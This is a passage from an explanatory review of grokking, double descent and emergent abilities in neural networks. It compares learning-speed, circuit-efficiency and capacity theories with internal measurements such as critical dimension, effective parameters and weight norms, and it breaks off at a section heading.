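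The results roughly matched this prediction. Small networks generalised faster than they could memorise and showed no delay. As networks got larger, the memorising time fell more steeply than the generalising time, until they memorised first and generalised later. Ranking ten tables, with primes from 97 to 139, by the network size at which the two times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). However, grokking typically began at sizes about 32% below those predicted.

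Song and Ye estimate that their networks store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising half the division table modulo 113 would take roughly 55,000 parameters. Yet networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their tables still generalised immediately. This favours learning speed over effective model complexity as an explanation of grokking, because a network that could memorise its data may learn the rule first.

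They then extrapolated their formulas to larger tables and predicted that beyond a prime of about 168, no network size would grok with every seed. The boundary was only approximate, as they found five cases of consistent grokking beyond it, at primes of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. A theory that correctly predicts this trend on tables it wasn't fitted to is more informative than one that only reproduces known curves.

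The same results fit poorly with the claim about model size. If size worked like training time, networks should go from memorising to generalising as they get larger. In Song and Ye's experiments, the smallest networks failed at both, somewhat larger ones generalised straight away, and the largest memorised first. The earlier experiment used a different network design and training settings, so this doesn't refute it, but the parallel between size and time doesn't seem to hold in general. Song and Ye's measurements also have limits. A network may do some memorising while it learns to generalise, which would affect the measured generalising time, and the offset in the prediction changes between training settings.

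### What the theory rules out

Each pattern has four adjustable numbers: its maximum, midpoint, speed and quality of generalisation. A model with three patterns therefore has twelve, plus a choice of which pattern is preferred. With so much freedom, it isn't surprising that the model can reproduce both curves, so the fit is weak evidence for a shared process.

In the equations, training accuracy can never fall, because every sigmoid only rises. Test accuracy must also stay at 100% once a preferred pattern that generalises perfectly has succeeded on every example. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a late collapse in networks that grok, which is visible in measures of attention similarity and depends on weight decay. If such a collapse also lowered test accuracy, the pattern model could not reproduce it. This would count against the sigmoids more than against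 the general idea, because patterns could still develop at different speeds if they were allowed to fade.

That general idea is hard to refute from test curves alone. If a network improves late, one can always say that it had a slow pattern, and if it doesn't, that it had none. Davies and colleagues don't explain how to find a pattern inside a network and measure how predictive it is over time. Song and Ye's random tables are a partial substitute for memorisation. Chou and colleagues later looked for the two speeds inside the network.

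The pattern model also has no term for label noise, although epoch-wise double descent in image classifiers depends heavily on wrong labels. Grokking needs no wrong labels, but Power and colleagues tested their effect by replacing the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy at about the same point as before. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation, while larger numbers hindered it significantly. One possible explanation, added after the fact, is that image classifiers need wrong labels to develop a harmful overfitting pattern, whereas a division table gives a network plenty to memorise anyway. Kubo and colleagues discuss the learning-speed theory but still see no consensus on how double descent arises in noisy data, and they argue that it needs a further mechanism.

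Experiments that change how fast parts of a network learn offer better support. Davies and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ziming Liu and others on a simplified model of grokking, with an embedding that represents the inputs and a decoder that turns them into answers. The model generalised sooner when the embedding had a larger learning rate than the decoder. Heckel and Yilmaz had already removed double descent from image classifiers by slowing the later layers. In both cases, the earlier part of the network learned faster relative to the later part, and the delay in generalisation or the double descent was reduced. This is what we would expect if the later part overfits before the earlier part has learned anything useful.

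### The opposite effects of weight decay

If slow patterns cause the late improvement in both double descent and grokking, it is odd that weight decay seems to affect the two in opposite ways. In double descent, weight decay limits the network's capacity and can stop the network from learning slow features, so the second improvement never happens. In grokking, it makes the late improvement happen sooner.

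Davies and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They speculate that in grokking, weight decay hinders the memorising solutions, so the general one develops faster. This is possible, but weight decay would then mainly hold back the slow pattern in one case and the overfitting pattern in the other. The equations can't explain this difference because they don't include weight decay.

Some of the conflict may come from comparing different strengths of weight decay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning two tasks took about 98,000 steps to grok at a weight decay of 0.1, and about 28,000 to 45,000 steps at 0.2 to 0.3. Without weight decay, they didn't grok. However, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that on addition modulo 97, too much weight decay prevents generalisation just as too little does. Strong decay can therefore block the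 slow solution in grokking, as it usually does in double descent.

Moderate weight decay remains a problem for the theory because it removes the second descent in the linear model of double descent but speeds up the late improvement in grokking. To predict both effects, the theory would have to specify how large the weights must be for each pattern, and therefore which pattern a given strength of decay hinders more.

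It would also have to specify which property of a pattern changes under weight decay. Results from networks learning two tasks suggest that weight decay affects when the general pattern develops. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a different model, in which delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay, and regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given level of test performance. In the pattern model, the effect on timing would be a change in the slow pattern's midpoint or speed, and the effect on attainable performance would be a change in its maximum or in the preference for it.

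## Whether the shared explanation survives measurement inside the network

Chou and colleagues looked inside trained networks for the fast and slow processes in the pattern-learning model, which are inferred from test curves. They found two speeds of learning in both grokking and epoch-wise double descent. However, the network's features slowly improved throughout training in grokking, while in double descent they got worse as test accuracy fell.

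### Splitting a network into representation and readout

Chou and colleagues write a network as

*f*(*x*) = *W φ*(*x*).

Here *φ*(*x*) is the representation, the list of features that the layers before the last one compute for an input *x*. *W* is the readout, which scores each possible answer. Most architectures end in a linear readout, so the same measurements work on very different tasks. Three of these measurements matter most here.

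The critical dimension measures how robustly the features separate the classes. The examples of each class form a cloud of points in the space of features. If we project that space at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions, the clouds eventually overlap. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates two clouds at least half the time, so a lower value means more robust separation.

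This differs from asking how well the best readout could do. Suppose two clouds have centres four units apart horizontally, and each has a horizontal standard deviation of one. A vertical boundary midway between them classifies 98% of the points correctly, however far the clouds spread vertically. After projection onto a line at 45 degrees, the best accuracy is still 98% if the vertical standard deviation is 0.1, but only 58% if it is 10. The best readout does equally well in both cases, but most other readouts do badly when the vertical spread is large.

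Linear-probe accuracy approximates the best accuracy a linear readout could achieve from a network's features. Chou and colleagues freeze the features, train a new linear readout (the probe) on them with strong weight decay, and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the probe does better, the features contain information that the network's readout does not use.

Kernel-label alignment measures whether examples with the same label have similar features. Under simplifying assumptions, including frozen features and a readout that starts at zero, it indicates how quickly a new readout would begin to learn. Chou and colleagues compute it separately for training and test examples. A higher value on the training examples means the readout's updates improve its predictions more on those examples than on new ones.

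### Slow features and a biased readout in grokking

Chou and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a transformer on each of three tasks, with three seeds per combination:

- Modular addition used the prime 113, with 6,328 unordered pairs of numbers.
- Permutation composition asked for the result of applying two reorderings of five objects in succession, with 14,400 ordered pairs.
- Sparse parity gave the network 40 values, each +1 or −1, and asked for the product of three of them without revealing which three.

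They dated the start of grokking to when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity, where guessing gets half the answers right. By then, the critical dimension had completed roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training data and 5–50% on test data, depending on the task and architecture.

The test figures are better evidence, because a network might separate the training examples of different classes just by memorising them. The figure at the low end, 5%, is very small. The sparse-parity transformer is also a weak case, because it clearly grokked with only one of its three seeds.

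The readout was biased towards the training set during this period. The gap between training and test alignment peaked at about the time training accuracy reached its maximum, then shrank towards zero as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in the comparison networks, which generalised without a long delay. Most of these had more training data, but the transformer trained on modular addition had the same amount and differed instead in output scale and learning rate, so extra data can't explain the whole difference.

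These results count against the popular explanation that Tanishq Kumar and others proposed in 2023, that grokking is a transition from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the features barely change and the network learns mostly by adjusting its readout, while in rich training the features reorganise around the task. Critical dimension moves well away from its initial value before the jump, whereas it would stay near that value until then if feature learning started only at the jump.

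A less strict version of the account survives. Feature learning could begin early and contribute most of its benefit later, since at least half of the improvement on test data comes after test accuracy begins to rise. Chou and colleagues also removed grokking in most of their comparison networks partly by reducing the output scale, which Kumar's group had identified as controlling how lazy training is. They describe their account as a refinement of the earlier one.

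Even within grokking, the features improved in different ways depending on the architecture. In the fully connected networks, the centres of different classes came to point in more similar directions, while the directions in which the classes spread became less similar. The reverse happened in the transformers. A shared test curve can therefore hide differences between architectures as well as between phenomena.

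### Deteriorating features in double descent

To study double descent, Chou and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise. With noisy labels, test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. As it fell, critical dimension rose and kernel-label alignment dropped, while the probe's accuracy on the correct labels levelled off. A good readout could still classify the images about as well as before, but the classes had become easier to confuse.

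The probe also predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network's own readout, for both training and test images. This fits Stephenson and Lee's finding that replacing the readout's weights removes double descent without raising test error.

When test accuracy began to recover, the features became more closely aligned with the noisy training labels than with the correct ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the noisy labels had come to dominate the readout's updates. This alone makes the recovery more puzzling, because a readout that learns wrong labels should do worse on new images. Kubo and colleagues found that mislabelled images were processed separately, which may explain the recovery, because it would let the network fit wrong labels without applying them to new images.

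Without label noise, test accuracy did not dip and none of these warning signs appeared. As the noise increased, both the dip and the signs became stronger.

Both effects therefore involve two speeds, but different things happen inside the network. In grokking, the readout fits the training set before the slowly improving features can support generalisation. In double descent, the features deteriorate and the readout then follows the noisy labels. A theory that specifies only which process is faster can't distinguish these cases. Some of the difference may come from the experimental setups, because the double descent runs used images and no weight decay, while the grokking runs used algorithmic tasks with weight decay, often very strong.

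### Label noise as a dividing line

Label noise is the simplest way to tell grokking from double descent in the standard experiments. Double descent in image classifiers usually appears only with label noise, which grokking doesn't need. But Heckel and Yilmaz saw double descent in a two-layer network without added noise, and a recent experiment found it alongside grokking in a quantum neural network.

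A quantum neural network is a circuit of adjustable quantum operations, whose settings an optimiser trains much as it would ordinary weights. In *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks*, Pranjić, Roth and Tutschku (2026) trained a circuit with two qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, to classify points in a plane into two concentric classes. A smooth boundary could separate the training classes perfectly, so wrong labels can't have caused the double descent.

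In one run with three layers, training error dropped below 10% by epoch 184. Test error fell to a local minimum of about 30%, then stayed flat until epoch 3,418. It dropped below 10% at epoch 5,477 and later reached zero. During the flat stretch, the frequencies that make up the network's output began to rearrange into rings, the pattern an ideal circular boundary would produce. As in Chou's networks, the internal solution was changing before test performance improved.

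Many of the quantum networks also showed double descent, with test error rising before it came back down. But Pranjić and colleagues placed all the test points close to the ideal boundary, where a small shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This makes their test error hard to compare with the average error of an image classifier.

The placement of the test points also affects what counts as grokking. Many runs passed the test soon after fitting the training data when the points were 0.15 from the boundary, but none did when they were 0.05 or less from it. Moving the test points does not affect training, so the same network can seem to generalise promptly on an easy test and to grok on a harder one.

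These networks also showed the kind of late collapse that the pattern-learning model can't reproduce. Many of the deeper ones generalised and then stopped generalising, while their training loss stayed flat and their weights grew. A weak penalty on the size of the weights largely prevented this collapse without changing when generalisation began.

### Why the MNIST example looks like an artefact

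Researchers often cite grokking on handwritten digits as evidence that it extends beyond algorithmic tasks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on MNIST by training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images and enlarging the network's initial weights.

They chose this recipe because of how performance depends on the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Many solutions with a large norm fit the training data, but those that generalise tend to have a moderate norm. A network with large initial weights therefore fits its data quickly and generalises only after its weights have shrunk. If weight decay of strength *γ* does all the shrinking, going from an initial norm *w*₀ to a good norm *w*\_c takes a time of about

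*t* = ln(*w*₀ / *w*\_c) / *γ*.

Halving the weight decay should thus double the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this inverse relationship on a small artificial problem.

When Chou and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with initial weights six times their usual size, early training damaged the features. Probe accuracy fell and critical dimension rose before the network generalised. The network's readout also overfitted much more than the probe did. Final test accuracy was only about 80%, compared with the nearly 98% they report for a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. The comparison would be weaker if the support vector machine had been trained on more than 1,000 images.

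With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and the damage disappeared. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) identified one reason large initial weights do harm. The correct outputs lie between 0 and 1, but the network starts with far larger outputs and has to learn to shrink them. In a two-class version of the task, ordinary initial weights cut the time to generalise from about 100,000 steps to about 100.

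Chou and colleagues also eliminated grokking in modular addition by changing the training setup, so the disappearance of the delay on MNIST isn't enough to make that example an artefact. A better reason to call it one is that the features improved before the jump in modular addition but got worse on MNIST. A new readout also learned modular subtraction better from the features of networks that had grokked addition than from those of networks that had generalised without the delay. So the delay on MNIST seems to be mostly recovery from a bad start rather than the slow discovery of a rule.

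Liu and colleagues themselves call the enlarged weights "a bit artificial". They say algorithmic tasks can show a dramatic delay with ordinary initial weights because better features can raise test accuracy on these tasks from chance to 100%, whereas on MNIST they might raise it from 95% to 100%.

### Counting effective parameters

Another internal measure does behave similarly in double descent and grokking. Jeffares and colleagues approximate training as a long series of small linear changes to the network's output. This lets them write each prediction as a weighted sum of the *n* training labels, plus a term that comes from the initial weights:

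prediction = *s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*y*ₙ + *c*.

For any set of inputs, they define

effective parameters = *n* × average of (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

A network that averaged all *n* training labels for every prediction would have one effective parameter, while a network that copied a single label each time would have *n*. A higher count therefore means predictions depend more on individual training examples. The count can differ between training and test inputs even when the network is the same.

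Jeffares and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. The effective number of parameters measured on training inputs kept rising with width, but the number measured on test inputs began to fall once the networks were large enough to fit the training set. Beyond that size, wider networks fitted their training data in a more complex way but made simpler predictions on new images.

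They found a similar separation in two cases of grokking, the MNIST example and a polynomial regression task. Test performance kept improving after the network had fitted its training data, and the two counts moved apart over the same period. The separation came later when generalisation did. The weight norm shrinks during grokking in the MNIST example but grows in the polynomial task, so shrinking weights can't explain the polynomial case, which this measure covers. The measure also needs no test labels, so it doesn't simply restate test error.

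This is still a shared symptom more than a shared cause. The double descent experiment varied network size, so it doesn't show that the measure tracks epoch-wise double descent. Neither of the grokking tasks was modular arithmetic, and one was the example that Chou and colleagues attribute to damaged features. If the two counts separate both when a network recovers from a bad start and when it discovers a rule, we can't use them to determine which happened.

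### Whether these puzzles need their own theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar question whether grokking and double descent need special explanations. They note that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, and that suitable regularisation should remove it. They contrast "narrow ad hoc hypotheses", which fit one odd result after the fact, with broad theories that also make predictions in other settings.

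They illustrate the danger with a parody, a "unified theory" of both effects based on prime numbers. They round a network's weights, count how many are prime, and show that the count tracks test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking. Like the effective-parameter count, the prime count needs no test labels. Tracking both curves is therefore not enough to establish a shared explanation, even when the measure comes from inside the network.

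The effects are still worth studying, and Jeffares and van der Schaar don't argue otherwise, because a rare counterexample can refute a general rule. Double descent shows that more training can help even after test error starts to rise, and grokking shows that a network can still be learning during a long plateau in test accuracy. Practitioners rarely see late improvements, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they seldom train a network for a hundred times longer than it takes to fit its data.

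Small experiments also allow tests that would be impractical on a large language model. Researchers know the exact rule behind a modular addition table, so they can check whether a network has found it. They can change one part of the setup at a time and repeat the run with many seeds, as Pranjić and colleagues did with 128 seeds for every circuit depth. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that groups with few resources can do such work, and that it is simple enough for mathematical analysis.

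The research has also had practical by-products. Work on double descent led to Heckel and Yilmaz's method of choosing different step sizes for different layers. Grokking research exposed numerical errors in softmax, the standard function for turning a network's scores into probabilities, and led to a more stable alternative.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that a noisy estimate of a theory's usefulness is still better than a random one, in reply to the objection that nobody can know in advance which theory will prove useful. A theory that links grokking and double descent has a good claim to attention by this standard because it aims to be broad, but it has to do better than the prime-number parody. Heckel and Yilmaz did so with their intervention, and Song and Ye did so with their predictions for larger tables. Chou and colleagues' two-speed explanation has not yet passed a comparable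 test, such as predicting how long a delay will last from measurements made before the jump.

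## Competition between memorising and generalising circuits as a common cause

The learning-speed theory leaves out emergent abilities, and it assumes without explanation that training eventually favours the general solution. In February 2024, Yufei Huang, Shengding Hu and three others tried to fill both gaps in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, the main attempt to explain all three effects together.

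They began with the theory of grokking that Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store every example. A circuit that computes the rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. Above some critical dataset size, it therefore needs smaller weights than the memorising circuit, and weight decay favours it.

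A circuit is more efficient if it needs a smaller weight norm to produce scores of a given size for the possible answers. Efficiency explains why training favours the general solution, but not why there is a delay. In a small simulation, Varma and colleagues gave the two circuits fixed outputs and let training adjust only how much each one contributed. Test loss fell late only when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When the two circuits were learned at the same speed, test loss fell straight away. The efficiency theory therefore adds to the idea of fast and slow patterns rather than replacing it.

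It also led to two new predictions, which Varma and colleagues confirmed. A network that had grokked lost its ability to generalise when they trained it further on a dataset well below the critical size. Networks trained on datasets near the critical size improved late and only partly, reaching a test accuracy of 83% in one run.

### Two curves and four regimes

Huang's group extended this theory to networks of different sizes by plotting two curves against model size. Memorisation capacity, the largest number of training examples a network can memorise, rises with model size, while the critical dataset size falls. A network's behaviour depends on how the size of its training set compares with both.

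| Regime | Can the network memorise all its training data? | Is the training set above the critical size? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | No | Not necessarily | Leftover training error pushes the network to generalise before it has fitted everything |
| Ungrokking | Yes | No | It memorises and does not generalise |
| Semi-grokking | Yes | Roughly equal to it | It generalises late and only partly |
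| Grokking | Yes | Yes | It generalises late and almost perfectly |

Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for a network that loses an ability it already had. In Huang's scheme, the term can also describe a network that never generalised.

When the training set is much smaller than the size at which the curves cross, increasing the network's size takes it through all four regimes in the order of the table. Test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, which is model-wise double descent. When the training set is larger than the crossing point, increasing the network's size takes it straight from progression to grokking, and test accuracy does not dip.

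This is more specific than the effective model complexity hypothesis, because the dip should begin where memorisation capacity exceeds the training set size and end where the critical dataset size falls below the training set size. But the efficiency argument only implies that a critical size exists, not that it falls as networks grow, so that fall requires separate evidence.

### Double descent on modular addition

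Huang and colleagues tested the scheme on addition modulo 113. They trained transformers at 15 widths from 4 to 100 and averaged the results over 11 seeds for each combination of width and training set.

| Training pairs | Share of the full table | Test accuracy as width increases |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 20% | Rises, falls to zero at widths 24 to 40, then partly recovers |
| 3,000 | 23% | Dips at widths 28 to 36, then recovers |
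| 4,000 | 31% | Rises with no dip |
| 5,000 | 39% | Rises with no dip |

With 2,600 pairs, even the widest networks reached only semi-grokking. Model-wise grokking, which Davies and colleagues had first shown, also appeared with the smaller training sets. It disappeared with more data, because small networks then generalised as soon as they could fit their training set.

None of these runs had wrong labels, so the dip can't come from fitting label noise, which causes it in most image classifiers. The dip is also far deeper than in those classifiers, which still get many images right at its lowest point.

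The scheme predicts a deeper dip when the rule is harder to learn, because a harder rule raises the critical dataset size. Huang and colleagues tested this by switching to (*a* + *b*)² mod 113 and keeping the training set at 3,000 pairs. The dip deepened, and test accuracy fell to zero at width 24.

The two tasks probably aren't equally hard to memorise, though. Huang and colleagues assumed they were because swapping *a* and *b* leaves the answer unchanged in each. But squares modulo 113 take only 57 different values, so an answer carries about 5.8 bits of information instead of 6.8. A network of a given size should be able to memorise more of these answers, so the dip would start at a smaller width, which would also make it wider. Some of the effect may therefore come from easier memorisation rather than harder generalisation.

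The amount of training data may also be too simple a measure. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that the highest test accuracy grokking can reach depends on how the training pairs are spread over the table, since each test pair needs training pairs close to it. They could control that limit by choosing the pairs deliberately. Partial generalisation could then come from patchy coverage as well as from two circuits of similar efficiency.

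### Whether capacity marks the start of grokking

In Huang's scheme, networks move from progression to grokking once they are large enough to memorise the whole training set. Song and Ye's experiments test this boundary most directly, using half a division table, which is a large training set for these tasks. Their smaller networks generalised promptly and their larger ones grokked, as the scheme predicts.

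But the change came at sizes well above those needed to memorise the tables. Song and Ye found that the size at which memorising becomes faster than generalising helped to predict where grokking began, even after accounting for capacity. Networks also did not grok consistently on their largest tables. If capacity were what mattered, a big enough network should grok on any table.

Capacity does seem to matter in language models when the amount of data varies instead. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences and estimated that they store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In models trained on ordinary text, test loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell once the data exceeded it.

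Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins at this point, but they are describing what Huang calls progression. Their model generalises because it has run out of capacity to memorise, whereas a network that groks has already fitted its training set. Their result supports the idea that limited capacity can force a model to generalise, but it doesn't connect this to the late improvement in grokking.

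### Two routes to generalisation

Huang's own measurements suggest that the scheme combines two mechanisms. With 3,000 training pairs, a network of width 8 generalised through progression while its weight norm rose markedly. A network of width 64 grokked on the same amount of data, and its norm fell. Huang and colleagues argue that the small network generalises because this reduces its remaining training error, while the large one switches to a more efficient circuit. On this account, the first and second rises in the double descent curve have different causes.

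Other work partly supports the claim that the norm falls. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small fully connected networks on modular arithmetic in 384 settings and tracked the norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a real delay before generalisation, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42.

But grokking doesn't require the weight norm to fall. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that networks still grokked when their weights were rescaled after every step to hold the norm constant. According to the fitted delay law, a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the time this took. The result is compatible with the efficiency theory, because at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still produces larger scores and so a lower training loss.

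Cases where the weight norm rises are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a transformer until it grokked addition modulo 113, then trained a second one on addition modulo 107 to match both the correct answers and the first network's output probabilities. With or without weight decay, the second network generalised from 20% of its addition table while its norm kept increasing. Ordinary training on that much data failed even after 30,000 steps. The first network's outputs may have conveyed something about the rule, so this isn't simply a competition between two circuits. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Golechha in which grokking occurred outside the expected range of norms without such help.

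Varma and colleagues predict that the strength of weight decay should not affect the critical dataset size, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. In Kataria's experiments, every network trained on at least 30% of its table. Nearly all grokked at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below a critical strength of weight decay, which would contradict the prediction. But the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and under the efficiency theory weak decay can make grokking very slow, so some of the networks that hadn't grokked might have generalised later.

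The largest gap in the scheme is epoch-wise double descent. The scheme's two axes are model size and the amount of data, and none of its four regimes has test error that falls, rises and falls again during one training run. Huang's group explained double descent across networks of different sizes, without the label noise that usually produces the epoch-wise form. Competition between two circuits also doesn't account for the deteriorating features that Chou and colleagues found in image classifiers trained on noisy data.

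### Turning addition into an emergent ability

To study emergence, Huang and colleagues added a second task that a network could only memorise. They mixed 3,000 addition pairs with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs whose answers were random. Each input included the operation symbol, so no input appeared in both tasks. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024.

Small networks no longer generalised on addition. Generalisation appeared only in networks about 1,570 times larger than those that generalised when trained on addition alone. As model size increases, the success rate stays near zero and then rises sharply, which looks like an emergent ability.

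Huang and colleagues ran each setting only three times and reported the best run. This shows what a network of that size can do, but it can make a gradual change look abrupt. If one run in five succeeds at a given size, the best of three will succeed about half the time.

Their explanation is that random answers follow no rule, so the network can't reduce its weights by replacing memorisation with a general circuit. It has spare parameters for the addition rule only when its capacity greatly exceeds the training data.

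By a simple estimate, a shortage of capacity is unlikely. With 113 possible answers, each memorised answer takes about 6.8 bits, so the largest mixture of 9,000 pairs contains about 61,000 bits. At Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, a network would need about 78,000 parameters to memorise everything. Even if the network trained only on addition had just 1,000 parameters, one 1,570 times larger would have about 1.6 million, about 20 times as many as it needed. A network short of capacity should also learn the rule first, because the rule replaces 3,000 separate answers.

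The number of random answers made little difference to the threshold, which is also odd if storage is the problem. This evidence is weaker because going from 3,000 to 6,000 random answers increases the total data by only half, and the sizes tested may have been too far apart to reveal a small shift.

In another supporting experiment, Huang and colleagues split each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, into one section used only for addition and another used only for the random answers. The ability then appeared in much smaller networks.

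This shows that sharing weights between the tasks hinders addition. Splitting a layer doesn't add capacity, so the result fits interference during training better than a lack of capacity. Singh and colleagues saw a related problem without random labels. A network trained on addition with two different moduli failed to generalise when either table had too little data. A table below its critical size may have a similar effect to random answers, because the network can only memorise it.

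### The step to language models

Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining resembles their mixture, because a language model must memorise many facts while learning general skills. This is an analogy, and they acknowledge that they studied only algorithmic tasks. A retitled version of the paper describes the work as a study of an "algorithm task" and no longer mentions circuits in its abstract.

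Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report the closest test in language models in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of web text mixed with invented biographies. With the share of biographies held fixed, small models recalled almost none of them, but above a threshold size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%. More training barely helped models below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy jumped in the same way on a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points.

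Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity spends it where it reduces the loss most. Suppose that loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *C* + *A M*^(−*α*), that biographies make up a share *r* of the data, and that each fact comes up with frequency *p* within them. One more bit of capacity spent on web text lowers the total loss by (1 − *r*) *A α M*^(−*α*−1), while one spent on a fact lowers it by *rp*. The facts are worth learning only when the second number is larger, which happens when

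*M* > [*A α* (1 − *r*) / (*rp*)]^(1/(*α*+1)).

As a model grows, extra capacity becomes less useful for web text, until it is more useful for learning the facts. The theory also predicts that the frequency at which a fact must appear to be learned falls as *M*^(−(*α*+1)). Gu, Lyu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text, and the measured exponent was 1.152. Huang's scheme has produced no comparable numerical prediction for language models.

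The result confirms that mixing data can create a threshold in model size. Here, broad and varied text hinders the learning of facts that the model has to memorise, which is almost the reverse of Huang's experiment, where material that can only be memorised hinders the learning of a general rule. The explanation also does not rely on weight norms or on one circuit being more efficient than another. Gu, Lyu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in a varied real dataset, where different facts and skills would have different thresholds.

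Other language-model results are only loosely related. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve in which reasoning about a network of linked facts improves and then worsens as models grow, with the best size depending on the network's complexity. This resembles double descent without the final recovery. Giving memory its own parameters has had mixed results. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) found a clear advantage in pairing small language models with large separate memories, but *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) found that a built-in lookup memory helped on only some scientific reasoning tasks.

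## Loss plateaus and sudden drops compared with grokking

In abrupt learning, the training loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, whereas in grokking it is already close to zero when performance on new examples improves. Every training example was new to Gopalani and Hu's transformers, so competition between a memorising and a general solution can't explain why the training loss stalled.

The two effects may still be related. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) reports that small networks learn several tasks suddenly however much data they get, and that limited data with strong regularisation turns this sudden learning into grokking. On this view, grokking is sudden learning preceded by a period of memorisation.

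### A growing signal behind a flat loss

The clearest case of a plateau without memorisation is sparse parity, the task of finding and multiplying the *k* relevant entries in a list of *n* values. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, with new random examples at every step. For almost all of the networks, error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

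A network that multiplies the wrong set of entries is right half the time, no better than guessing, even if only one entry in the set is wrong. With 50 entries, three of which matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

How long training took to find the right set depended mostly on the network's starting weights, since runs that shared them finished at similar times even when they saw different examples. Training also does not seem to find the set by random search, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately and none of a million runs did.

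Barak and colleagues instead found a weak but consistent signal in the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. They analysed a single neuron that sums its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. For a simple loss that rewards agreement with the right answer *y*, the average push on the weight of input *x*ᵢ is

average of *y xᵢ* × [1 if the inputs sum to zero or more, otherwise 0].

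*y* is the product of the *k* relevant inputs, so multiplying it by a relevant input cancels that input and leaves a product of *k* − 1 inputs. Multiplying it by an irrelevant input gives a product of *k* + 1 inputs. The shorter product correlates more strongly with the sign of the sum, so the relevant weights get larger gradient updates.

For example, with 51 inputs of which two are relevant, the average push is about 0.056 on a relevant weight and 0.0011 on an irrelevant one. With four relevant inputs, the average push is only 0.0011 even on a relevant weight. A single example pushes a weight by 1, 0 or −1, so it takes many examples to detect the average. The average push on a relevant weight becomes as large as its typical random error after about 160 examples with two relevant inputs, but only after about 380,000 with four.

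This explains why learning takes so long, but not why the loss stays flat while it happens. For that, Barak and colleagues solved a simplified network that divides the inputs into *k* groups with one relevant input each, takes a weighted sum of every group, and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight *w* follows

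d*w*/d*t* = *w*², so *w* = 1/(1 − *t*),

with time scaled so that training ends at *t* = 1. The irrelevant weights stay at 1. They add noise to each sum, and the network answers reliably only when *w* is large enough to outweigh that noise in all three groups. With 101 inputs per group, the error is approximately:

| Share of training time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 49.97% |
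| 50% | 2 | 49.80% |
| 80% | 5 | 47.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 34.1% |
| 95% | 20 | 6.5% |
| 97% | 30 | 0.4% |

The relevant weights double in the first half of training, but error falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. Growth then speeds up because the relevant weights reinforce each other. This one equation produces both the plateau and the sudden drop, which were assumptions in the pattern-learning model. Barak and colleagues also proved that, with three or more large groups, error stays above 49% for nearly all of training.

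Real networks don't follow this equation exactly, but their weights showed the same kind of hidden progress. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss was flat, and faster than it would have under random drift.

The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. Very wide networks with polynomial activation functions improved on sparse parity from the start, especially with large batches.

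### Slow attention in small transformers

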